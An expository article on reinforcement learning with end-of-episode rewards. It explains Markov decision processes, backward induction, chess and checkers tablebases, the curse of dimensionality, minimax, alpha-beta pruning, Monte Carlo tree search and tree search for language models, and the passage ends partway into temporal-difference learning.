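# Reinforcement learning from end-of-episode rewards in very large state spaces, and how it differs from planning with a known model

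## States, actions and a single score at the end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, tries an action, receives a numerical reward that rates the result, and changes its behaviour so that later rewards tend to be higher. Engineers have used it for games, robots and power systems. More recently, it has become central to training large language models, as Chen, Chi and colleagues note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

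In many of these tasks, the agent receives a score only once, after its last decision. A chess program's score depends on whether it won or lost, and a language model's score on a maths problem depends on whether its final answer was correct. Individual moves and lines of the solution are not scored. If the agent has an accurate description of how the environment works, it can compute what to do in advance, which is called planning. Otherwise, it can make many attempts and learn from their scores. Researchers use the same mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, for both problems.

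### The parts of a Markov decision process

A state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. In chess, it is the position on the board plus a few facts the pieces don't show, such as whether a king may still castle. For a language model, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus every token so far, where a token is the word or word fragment the model writes in one step. A state is called Markov if, given that state and the action, earlier history makes no difference to the odds of what follows. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, treat this as a restriction on the choice of state and not on the kind of problem, so if some past event still matters, the state has to include it.

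An action is a choice available to the agent in a state. A chess position typically offers a few dozen legal moves. A language model picks its next token from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The transition rule P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. For text, the next state is always the old text with the new token added at the end. Chess has no randomness either, but the opponent counts as part of the environment, so the next position in which the agent has to move depends on the opponent's reply.

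The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. For chess, Sutton and Barto suggest +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They argue that a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. *BV-Blend* (2026), a paper on training language models with automatically checkable rewards, uses 1 if a maths checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise.

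One complete attempt at the task is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, H. The return from decision t onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come:

G(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(H)

With an end-of-episode reward every term except the last is zero, so that

G(1) = G(2) = … = G(H) = r(H)

Every decision in the episode therefore has the same return, whether it was a blunder or the winning move. The return also doesn't depend on how long success took. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot that gets +1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times shows no improvement after training for a while, because a slow escape and a quick one both return 1. For tasks that never end, researchers usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which keeps the sum finite and makes delay reduce the return. A sum over H decisions is finite anyway, and Chen and colleagues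 leave the factor out for episodes in general, as do Han and Hu for text.

### Values and the Bellman equation

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A language model is a policy because it computes a probability for every possible next token at each step. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return when the agent starts from s and follows the policy to the end of the episode. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

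If the final score can only be 0 or 1, both quantities are probabilities of success. For example, if a half-written solution has a value of 0.3, the model would reach the right answer about 30% of the time over many attempts to complete it. The value depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same half-written solution would have a higher value under a stronger model.

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is best from every state at once, and it needs no randomness. Write V⋆ and Q⋆ for its values. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which takes two lines:

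V⋆(s) = the maximum over actions a of Q⋆(s, a)

Q⋆(s, a) = r(s, a) + the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · V⋆(s′)

with V⋆ equal to zero once the episode is over. In words: a state is worth as much as the best action available in it, and an action is worth its immediate reward plus the average worth of the states that can follow, each weighted by its probability. When the only reward comes at the end, r is zero for every decision but the last, and before then the value of an action is just the average value of what comes next. A similar equation holds for any fixed policy, with an average over that policy's own choices in place of the maximum.

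The equation relates each state's value to the values of possible next states, so there is no need to consider whole episodes. A problem with n states gives n equations in n unknowns, and anyone who knows P can in principle solve them, for instance by value iteration.

An agent that knows Q⋆ can pick the action with the highest Q⋆ value in its current state without knowing where that action leads. If it knows only V⋆, it has to work out the consequences of each action before it can compare them, so it needs an environment model, meaning the rules that give the next state for each state and action.

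### Three kinds of access to an environment

How hard the problem is depends a good deal on what the agent can find out about its environment. The agent has the most information when it is given the rules, with P and r specified for every state and action by a table or a formula. It can then calculate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation exactly, without a single trial. But it may still not have a solution, just as a person can understand completely how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it, an example Sutton and Barto mention.

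A simulator that can restart from any state offers somewhat less than a known model. The agent specifies a state and an action and gets back one next state, drawn with the correct probability. It never sees the probabilities themselves, but it can sample the same state and action as many times as needed, even if it doesn't know how to reach that state. Such a simulator is called a "generative model", a term unrelated to generative AI. Chen and colleagues point out that this access effectively removes the need to explore. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, consider it mainly of theoretical interest, because agents in practice can rarely sample from any state at will. That is surely true of a robot or a medical treatment, but less so of software.

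A weaker and more practical version is "local access", which *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) describes as letting the agent return only to states it has already visited. Most simulators can support this because it only requires saving a checkpoint. Even so, according to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), almost no earlier research on algorithms had used it.

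An agent that learns only from experience starts each episode at the beginning, acts, and sees what happens, so it must reach a late state before it can learn anything about it. Chen and colleagues separately treat the case where the agent has only a log of earlier attempts, possibly made by another policy, and cannot try anything new.

Stronger access to the environment can always provide what weaker access does. Written rules are enough to build a simulator, and a simulator restarted only from the beginning of an episode gives ordinary experience. An agent with weaker access can only estimate what stronger access would provide.

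Chess and the maths problem do not fit neatly into this scheme. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, but not how the opponent will reply, so a planning program needs some assumption about the opponent. For the language model, the transition rule is simply to append each new token. A trainer can restart the model from any half-finished solution by feeding the text back in, and can run the checker on any finished answer. In principle, this is close to the best access possible. Trainers nevertheless sample answers and learn from the scores because, as Han and Hu observe, there are far too many possible responses to enumerate. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens already allows about 10⁴⁵ different texts of ten tokens. The size of a problem can therefore be a reason to learn from experience even when the rules are known.

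### The twenty-stage lock

These differences are easy to count in a much smaller problem, the twenty-stage lock. Each stage has two buttons, one of which is right, and the right buttons stay the same from one episode to the next. Every press moves the agent to the next stage. The agent stays on the clean track as long as it presses the right buttons, but a single wrong press moves it permanently to a spoiled track, where it continues to stage 20 but its presses no longer affect the score. After the twentieth press, the score is 1 if all twenty presses were right and 0 otherwise.

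The agent can see its stage and whether the track is spoiled. These make a proper state, since nothing else about the past affects the score. Including the stage in the state is standard. Belomestny and colleagues do the same for problems whose rules change from step to step, by making one copy of the states for each step. There are 39 states here, two for each of the twenty stages except the first, because no episode starts on the spoiled track. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible button sequences, and exactly one of them scores.

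The gap between 39 and a million comes from the choice of state. In the 39-state description, a single fact, clean or spoiled, replaces the history of presses. The state could also be the full list of presses so far, which satisfies the Markov requirement just as well but gives the lock 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 states, one for each partial sequence. Text generation uses this kind of state, because any earlier word may matter to what comes later and no short summary is known to keep everything relevant.

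The lock also shows how much a value depends on the policy. If the policy presses buttons at random, the value on the clean track is 1/2 at stage 20 and 1/1,048,576 at the start. The right first press has an action value of 1/524,288 and the wrong one has 0. The difference is less than two millionths because a random player will almost certainly go wrong later, even after a correct first press. Under the optimal policy, the two action values are 1 and 0.

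Theorists call problems of this type combination locks, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the construction back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In the version that Foster and Rakhlin (2023) use in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, a wrong action leads straight to a terminal state. In the version in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), as in the twenty-stage lock, the agent keeps moving on the wrong side until the last step. An agent that learns only from experience can see when it is on the spoiled track, but it cannot tell that this track is worse until it first scores 1, because both tracks have given it only zeros.

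If the rules are written down, the agent has a table of 78 entries, one for each state and button, and can work out the winning sequence from it. If it has a restartable simulator, it can go straight to stage 20 on the clean track and try both buttons. If it can learn only from experience, it has to press nineteen right buttons in a row before it can find out anything about the twentieth. The lock and the score are the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in what the agent can compute or learn and in how much computation or experience it needs.

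## Solving a known problem backwards, and why size defeats it

Someone who has the lock's written rules can find the winning sequence without pressing a button, by working backwards from the end. The rules show which state and button at stage 20 give a score of 1. The best button at stage 19 is the one that leads to that state, and they can repeat this step back to the start.

This method is called backward induction. It needs a list of the states at each stage, the actions available in them, the transition rule P and the reward r. At the last stage, an action's value is its reward, so the program stores the highest reward available in each state and the action that earns it. It then moves back one stage and applies the Bellman equation, where the only values on the right-hand side are those it has already stored. Updating a state's value from the values of its possible next states is called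 a backup.

The equation takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, considered a process of N decisions in which only the final state counts, which is the case of an end-of-episode reward. If action k turns state p into state T(p, k), and f(N, p) is the best final score obtainable from p with N decisions left, then

f(N, p) = the maximum over actions k of f(N − 1, T(p, k))

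Solving a problem backwards relies on the principle that, whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be the best possible for the state it led to. The obvious alternative is to list every sequence of decisions and compare the results. Bellman thought this impractical even for a moderate number of stages, and blamed "a demand for too much information". Each sequence is a complete plan for every stage to come, but an agent only needs to know what to do in its current state.

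### Solving the lock in 78 evaluations

Stage 20 has four actions to evaluate. On the clean track, the right button is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. On the spoiled track, both are worth 0. The clean state therefore gets a value of 1 and the spoiled state a value of 0.

At stage 19 there is no immediate reward, so each button is worth whatever the next state is worth. On the clean track, the right button leads to a state worth 1 and the wrong button to a state worth 0. Repeating this calculation one stage at a time carries the final score back to stage 1, where the right button is also worth 1 and the wrong one 0. This takes 78 evaluations in total, two at stage 1 and four at each of the other nineteen stages. A lock with forty stages would need 158 evaluations, although it has about a trillion possible sequences.

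Many problems have no clear last stage to start from. In chess, for example, pieces can move back to where they came from. Value iteration therefore starts from a guess, usually zero for every state, and sweeps through all the states repeatedly. Each sweep replaces every value with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, calculated from the previous sweep's values. The algorithm stops when the largest change in a sweep is smaller than a chosen tolerance. With a discount factor γ below 1, each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so a small final change guarantees a small error. If episodes last at most H decisions, H sweeps give the exact answer.

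On the lock, the first sweep changes only the clean state at stage 20, the second changes stage 19, and the twentieth changes stage 1. The twenty-first changes nothing, so the program stops after 21 × 78 = 1,638 evaluations. Most of these are unnecessary, because a program that updates the stages from last to first and uses each new value immediately is doing backward induction and needs only one sweep.

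With S states and A actions, a sweep takes S × A action evaluations. Each evaluation averages over the possible next states, so if any state can follow any other, a sweep takes S × S × A multiplications. The program also has to store S values, but both the computation and the storage are manageable when S is 39.

### Chess endgames and checkers

Backward induction has been most successful in board games, where programmers call it retrograde analysis. With two players, the program takes the maximum value over one side's moves and the minimum over the other's, which assumes that the opponent plays perfectly.

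An endgame tablebase gives the outcome of every chess position with a certain number of pieces. To build one, a program first marks every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then works backwards, marking a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first.

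The tables grow quickly as pieces are added. Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* counts about 26 billion positions with five pieces, 3.8 trillion with six, 424 trillion with seven and 38,000 trillion with eight. The first free tablebase for all seven-piece endings dates from 2018 and takes up about 18 terabytes. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof credits it to Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man.

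Nobody has a full set of tables for eight pieces. In 2025 the chess site Lichess put part of one online. Lichess' *Op1* describes it as 63 tebibytes covering 1.3% of eight-piece positions. De Man has since written a program that could in principle generate the rest on ordinary hardware. In May 2026, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he reported that he had finished two of the 2,520 tables. One of them, four knights against two rooks, took under six hours. He estimated about twelve days for each of the largest tables without pawns and a month for each of those with one pawn. He considered the computation feasible, but the complete set would need 1.5 to 2 petabytes of storage, and he didn't know who would host it.

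Checkers is the largest game in which this approach has settled the result from the opening position. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They first worked backwards through all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces and compressed the results into a 237-gigabyte database. The eight-piece part took seven years to compute the first time, from 1989 to 1996, and a month when they repeated it in 2001. They then searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions in the database. This often happened quickly because checkers forces players to capture when they can.

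The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, so the two parts together covered less than a millionth of the game's 5 × 10²⁰. That was enough because the proof requires only one good reply to each possible opponent move. The solution is therefore a strategy from the opening position and doesn't give the right move in every position. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that a table covering every position would have taken about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, which they called impractical.

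### The curse of dimensionality

A state usually consists of several variables, and every combination of their values is a separate state, so N variables that each take M values give M^N states. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, work this out for M = 100. One variable gives 100 states, two give 10,000, three give a million and five give ten billion. Computers of the time could handle two variables, but three were too many for their fast memory.

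Each extra variable multiplies the size of the table by 100, so a machine with a million times as much memory can handle only three more variables. A large server can now hold ten billion numbers, but a robot arm with seven joints, each described by an angle and a speed, has 14 variables and 10²⁸ states at this resolution. In 1957 Bellman named this growth in the number of states the "curse of dimensionality".

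With backward induction, the work therefore no longer grows exponentially with the number of stages, as it does when a program lists every sequence, but it still grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. The lock is easy only when it is described with 39 states. If the state were the full list of presses, backward induction would take about 2.1 million evaluations, more work than trying every sequence. It saves nothing for text either, because each state there is also the full sequence so far.

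Board games fall somewhere in between. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) samples two million positions from a set that contains every legal one. Tromp and his collaborators looked for a game that reaches each sampled position or a proof that none can, and about 5.5% of the set turned out to be legal. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions on the standard Go board, which is about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰. The table shows how long one sweep would take on an imaginary machine that backs up a billion billion states per second.

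| Problem | Number of states | Time for one sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty-stage lock | 39 | effectively none |
| Chess with seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | less than a thousandth of a second |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | about 8 minutes |
| Chess | 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ years |
| Go, 19 × 19 board | 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | about 10¹⁴⁵ years |
| Texts of 1,000 tokens, vocabulary of 32,000 | about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ | about 10⁴⁴⁸⁰ years |

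The time for chess is about a billion times the age of the universe. Storage is no easier, since Go has far more positions than the observable universe has atoms (about 10⁸⁰). The number of Go positions also understates the number of states. Under the rules that Tromp and Farnebäck use, a player may not recreate an earlier position, so the legal moves depend on the history of the game, and the state has to include that history.

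This difficulty remains even when the rules are fully known. They are enough to calculate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for any one state, given the values of the states that follow it, but the method needs this calculation for every state.

### Ways to shrink the problem

Merging states that must have the same value saves work. In chess, a position and its mirror image are equivalent if neither side can castle, and so are two positions that differ only in which colour plays which side. According to Kryukov, these symmetries merge at most 16 positions into one, and fewer when there are pawns. Going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by about 90, so adding one piece more than cancels the saving.

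Merging can do much better when only a little of the state matters. To count legal Go positions, Tromp and Farnebäck built up the board point by point and merged all partial boards that could be completed in the same ways. They counted 10¹⁷⁰ positions while tracking at most a few hundred billion classes at a time, although this still took more than 250,000 processor-hours. The method works because what is happening along the edge of the finished part is enough to determine which completions are legal. But who wins can depend on stones anywhere on the board, and nobody knows a comparably short summary for that.

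A program can also leave out states that it doesn't need. The partial eight-piece tablebase on Lichess contains positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. Neither pawn can get past the other without a capture, so every move leads either to another position in the set or, after a capture, to a seven-piece position that is already solved. A program can therefore solve the set exactly without the other 98.7% of eight-piece positions, and the set includes about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

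Such closed sets are hard to find. To solve one ending with a rook and three pawns against a rook and a pawn, the program needs the results of 175 other eight-piece endings, because pawns can promote to different pieces. Assuming that players always choose a queen would cut this to 8, but Lichess notes that this would make some answers wrong. Restricting the sweep to reachable positions doesn't help with chess as a whole either, because Tromp's figure of 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ already excludes unreachable positions. Checkers has roughly the square root of the number of positions in chess, and Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time.

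A third possibility is to describe the problem one variable at a time, in a factored description. For example, 100 on/off switches might form a ring in which each switch's next setting depends only on its own current setting and those of its two neighbours. Eight table entries per switch, or 800 in all, describe how the whole system changes under a given action, even though it has about 10³⁰ states. The values can be harder to describe, because a switch's setting depends on five switches two steps earlier and on all of them fifty steps earlier. A score at the end can therefore depend on every switch at the start, and an exact table of values may need an entry for every combination of settings.

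Theory also gives reason to doubt that a cleverer description will make the method practical in general. Tromp and Farnebäck cite Robson's 1983 proof that Go is EXPTIME-complete when the board can be any size, so any algorithm that solves every position must take exponentially growing time on the hardest ones as the board grows. The proof doesn't rule out a shortcut for the 19 × 19 board, but nobody has found one.

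Larger problems usually require giving up on a complete, exact table. For a problem with five variables, Bellman and Dreyfus proposed in 1959 to store 3,003 coefficients of a formula that approximates the values, instead of storing all ten billion values.

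## Searching ahead from the current state

An agent only has to choose an action in its current state, so it doesn't need a table of values covering every possible state. It can instead work out where each action leads, do the same from the states it reaches, and continue for as many steps as time allows. Programmers call this lookahead, or search. The states form a tree, with the current state at the root and leaves where the search stops. After acting, the agent builds a new tree from its new state. It still needs an environment model or a restartable simulator.

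### Minimax with a depth limit

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first considered following every line of play to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves in a position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and forty such pairs of moves give 10¹²⁰ games. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one per microsecond would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (His figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶.)

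He proposed stopping the search after a few moves and scoring the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is. In his example, a queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1, with smaller terms for weak pawns and the number of available moves.

The program then works backwards through the tree, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. This method, called minimax, is backward induction on a small tree, with estimates at the leaves instead of final results.

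The better a program's estimates are, the less far ahead it needs to look. In Nim, a simple formula shows exactly which positions are won, so looking one move ahead is enough for perfect play. The formulas for chess are rough, and they fail badly in the middle of an exchange, when a player who has just taken a queen seems to have a large lead until the opponent takes one back. Shannon therefore wanted programs to apply the formula only in quiet positions.

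### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning lets minimax skip much of the tree without changing its answer. In Shannon's example, the program has scored White's first move at +1. If the first reply it tries to White's second move scores −7, it can skip the other two replies, because the second move is already worse for White than the first.

With b moves in every position and a depth of d, the full tree has b^d leaves. In the best case, alpha-beta examines only

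b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up and down. This is roughly b^(d/2), because the program has to consider all of one side's moves but only one good reply to each.

Chess has about 35 moves per position, so looking four moves ahead for each side produces 2.3 trillion leaves without pruning and 3 million with the best possible pruning. Go has about 250 moves per position, so the same depth produces 1.5 × 10¹⁹ leaves without pruning and 7.8 billion with the best possible pruning.

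The best case requires trying the strongest move first, which good programs usually do. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions where the programs could skip moves, the first move they tried let them skip the rest over 90% of the time, except near the leaves. The paper also lists four chess programs that searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum.

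So pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach, but the work still grows exponentially with depth. At best, pruning would cut Shannon's 10¹²⁰ games to about 10⁶⁰, which would take his machine more than 10⁴⁶ years to search.

### Why a depth limit fails on the lock

In chess, an evaluation function scores positions long before the game ends, but the twenty-stage lock has no such function unless someone writes one. If the agent counts every unfinished episode as zero, a search nineteen presses deep has 524,288 leaves, all worth zero, and both choices of first button look equally good. Only a search of all twenty presses, with 1,048,576 leaves, can tell them apart. With no opponent, the agent can't use an opponent's replies to rule out moves. It can stop when it finds the reward of 1, but on average it must check about half the leaves to find it.

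A shallower search helps only near the end of the episode. An agent that can look ten presses ahead has to guess the first ten buttons, so it reaches stage 11 on the clean track once in 1,024 attempts on average, and plays perfectly from there.

The agent can avoid this problem in two ways. First, it can merge all the sequences that lead to the same state, which leaves 39 states and amounts to backward induction. Chess programs also merge repeated positions, but Plaat and colleagues found that this made the smallest possible tree only about four times smaller at a depth of nine. Second, the agent can use an evaluation function that gives 1 to the clean track and 0 to the spoiled one. Looking one press ahead is then enough, but this function is V⋆, the solution the agent was searching for.

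### Sampling the possible outcomes

If actions have random results, the full tree also needs a branch for every state that might follow. An action with a million possible outcomes makes even two steps of lookahead impractical. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) showed that a restartable simulator avoids this problem. From the current state, the algorithm tries each of the k actions C times in the simulator. It does the same from each resulting state, down to a depth of H. It then works back up the tree, averaging over the C samples for each action and taking the best action in each state.

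The algorithm makes about (kC)^H simulator calls in total, regardless of the number of states. C samples may give little information about which states are likely to follow, but the algorithm only needs their average value. The sample size needed for a good average depends on the required accuracy and the range of values, much as an opinion poll doesn't need more people in a larger country.

Sparse sampling avoids the curse of dimensionality and works even with infinitely many states, but its computation grows exponentially with the horizon, whereas backward induction's does not. With two actions and three samples of each, searching twenty steps ahead takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ calls to the model, and the agent has to repeat the search at every decision.

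The guarantee requires far more computation. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem's formulas give a depth of 101 and nearly nine trillion samples per action, or more than 10¹³⁰⁰ calls. Nobody could run the algorithm with these settings, but the theorem shows what the amount of computation depends on.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. Their example is a tree with two actions at every step and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf, which is essentially the lock with the full list of presses as its state. Any algorithm that has only a simulator needs on the order of 2^H calls to find the leaf, even if it can restart from any state, because there are 2^H leaves to search.

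Discounting can let a search look only a limited number of steps ahead, because more distant rewards hardly matter. When the only reward is an undiscounted score at the end of the episode, the search has to reach the end or rely on an estimate of the final score.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling spends as much effort on bad actions as on good ones. Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree unevenly, with most of the work going to the actions that have done best so far. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, describe four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

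1. Selection: starting at the root, it follows promising actions down the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new state to the tree.
3. Simulation: it estimates the value of the new state, classically by playing random moves to the end of the episode (a playout).
4. Backpropagation: it updates the average score and the visit count of every action on the path.

The usual rule for selection is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". In each state s, the program takes the action with the highest value of

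X(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where X(s, a) is the average score after action a, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the program chose a there, and c sets how much it explores. Suppose a state has 100 visits. One action has an average of 0.6 over 90 visits, and another has 0.4 over 10. With c = √2, the totals are 0.92 and 1.36, so the program tries the second action next. If that action keeps doing badly, its bonus shrinks and the program returns to the first.

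Each random playout ends with a real score, so the program doesn't need an evaluation function. The average score estimates a position's value when both sides play at random. That is a poor estimate of its value under good play, but it can still rank moves if stronger positions win more random games. This made the method attractive for Go, where nobody had found an evaluation that worked as well as counting pieces does in chess. AlphaZero later replaced the playouts with a neural network's estimates.

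Playouts don't help with the lock, because random presses almost never earn a reward. Until a playout earns one, every average is zero and the formula spreads visits evenly between the buttons.

UCT can do much worse than trying every sequence if the early scores are misleading. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example equivalent to a lock that awards partial scores for wrong presses. In a twenty-stage version, a first wrong press at stage 1 scores 0.95, at stage 2 it scores 0.90, and so on down to 0 at stage 20. Twenty right presses score 1. The program finds lower scores as it follows the right path further, so it spends most of its playouts on early wrong presses. The bonus eventually makes it return to the right path, but grows so slowly that this can take an enormous number of playouts. Coquelin and Munos conclude that the number of playouts can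 grow like a tower of exponentials, with nearly as many levels as the tree.

For a variant of UCT with a larger bonus, they put the minimum for a tree of depth 20 at 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ playouts. That number is unreliable because the derivation squares a quantity repeatedly but adds the exponents as 1 + 2 + 3 + … instead of 1 + 2 + 4 + …. With the correct sum, the derivation gives no useful bound at this depth. Laurent Orseau and Munos repaired the proofs in 2024. The minimum still grows at least doubly exponentially with depth, but this growth starts only in deeper trees.

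Coquelin and Munos also propose a safer rule with a much larger bonus near the root. It avoids these failures, but the program then tries both actions almost equally often for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even if every reward is 0 in one branch and 1 in the other.

### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

More search can also make decisions worse when the evaluation function is inaccurate. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) found an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper with minimax makes the decision more and more random.

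For example, suppose an evaluation function labels positions as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. The program looks one move ahead for each side, with two options each, so there are four leaves. If all four are really lost, the search wrongly returns a win only 2% of the time, because both replies to the same move have to be mislabeled. If all four are won, it wrongly returns a loss 3.6% of the time. But if each of the program's moves allows one reply that wins for it and one that loses, the position is lost and the search returns a win 17% of the time, because mislabeling either of the two losing replies is usually enough to cause the error.

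Searching deeper helps when neighbouring positions tend to have the same outcome, and can hurt when wins and losses are scattered. This probably explains much of why chess programs benefit from depth, since a player who is a rook ahead usually stays ahead after most reasonable moves. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that early mathematical models predicted worse play from deeper search, while real programs played better, and that a more suitable model of the evaluation error removes the contradiction. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) still listed the question of which combinations of factors matter most as open. Researchers have also built artificial chess-like games in which UCT gets worse with more search.

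### Tree search over text

For a language model, the root of the tree is the question and each branch adds more text. Branching at every token would give tens of thousands of options each time, so programs usually treat a sentence or a reasoning step as one action and sample a handful of candidates from the model. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) distinguishes searching while answering a question from searching to produce training data.

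DeepSeek tried training with search while developing its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers split answers into steps and searched for solutions using a value model, a network that estimates how promising a partial answer is. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process. This didn't scale. The space of possible texts is far larger than that of chess, and when they limited how far each node could expand, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also guides every step, and they found it hard to train one accurate enough to sustain improvement. R1 instead learned from the scores of complete sampled answers. The developers added that search could still help at answering time, and that their failure didn't show the approach couldn't work.

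Later work has had more success, partly by avoiding these difficulties. In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built tree search into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They scored branches by running a checker on finished answers instead of using a learned value model, and searched only on problems that the model usually failed. They also stored correct solutions to avoid searching for them again. The model averaged 62.95% on maths benchmarks, a record for its size at the time, and the method used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than simply training for longer.

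A larger search budget at answering time doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran an AlphaZero-style search on school maths problems with Llama 2, a 2023 model. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.6% when they raised the budget from about 7,000 to 17,000 tokens per problem, because the search kept returning to a few candidates it had favoured early and neglected better ones. They changed the rule at the root so that the search divides its effort equally among all candidates, drops the worse half, and repeats the process with the rest. This version reached 58.4% with the larger budget, only about three points more than it achieved with roughly a tenth of the tokens.

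Zhang and colleagues found that the visit counts cause another problem. Two branches may contain the same idea in different words, but UCT counts them separately and gives each its own exploration bonus. In their analysis, if every inferior idea has m equivalent wordings, exploring them takes m times as much search in the long run. They trained a small addition to the language model to estimate how familiar a line of reasoning is, and used this estimate in place of the visit count. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition maths problems for Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters.

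| Training | One sampled answer | Standard tree search | Search with learned counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without tree search | 52.0% | 59.7% | – |
| With standard tree search | 53.3% | 62.1% | – |
| With learned counts | 54.0% | 63.8% | 66.5% |

Most of the gain comes from searching at answering time. Without that search, the model trained with learned counts is only two points better than the one trained without any tree search. The comparison also somewhat favours search, which generates many answers and rewards those that agree with the majority, so some of its advantage may come from voting.

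## Estimating values from experienced outcomes

An agent without an environment model can't calculate where its actions lead, but it can play episodes and record their outcomes. Methods that do this are called model-free. The simplest ones keep a table with one estimate for each state or state-action pair, and adjust an estimate whenever the agent encounters the corresponding state or pair.

Without a model, the agent needs action values to choose between actions. The update rules for state values and action values are much the same, but the rules for state values are easier to read.

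### Averaging final scores

Monte Carlo estimation waits until an episode is over. For every state s in the episode, with G the return from that point on, the program then makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ G − V(s) ]

The arrow means "becomes", and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the return. If α is 1/n on the nth visit, V(s) is the average of the returns so far. For example, returns of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give estimates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A fixed α gives recent episodes more weight, which is useful while the agent's policy is still changing. With an end-of-episode reward, every state in the episode has the same return G, which is the final score.

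In *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto apply this to blackjack, where the only reward is +1, 0 or −1 at the end of the game. Their version has just 200 states and the rules are known, but backward induction would first need the probability of every outcome, such as the chance of winning after stopping at 14 against each card the dealer might show. Calculating these probabilities is laborious and error-prone, whereas simulating games is easy. After 500,000 simulated games, the averages were very close to the true values of the tested policy, which was to take cards until reaching 20 or 21.

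A Monte Carlo average over n episodes is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. Its typical error is proportional to 1/√n, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many episodes. The work needed for one state doesn't depend on how many other states there are, and an agent that can start episodes from a few important states can ignore the rest. But an agent that always takes the same action in a state gets no returns for the alternatives, so it can't find out whether they are better.

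### Learning from the next estimate

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, can update a value after a single step. If the agent receives reward r and moves from s to s′, the one-step version, TD(0), makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + V(s′) − V(s) ]

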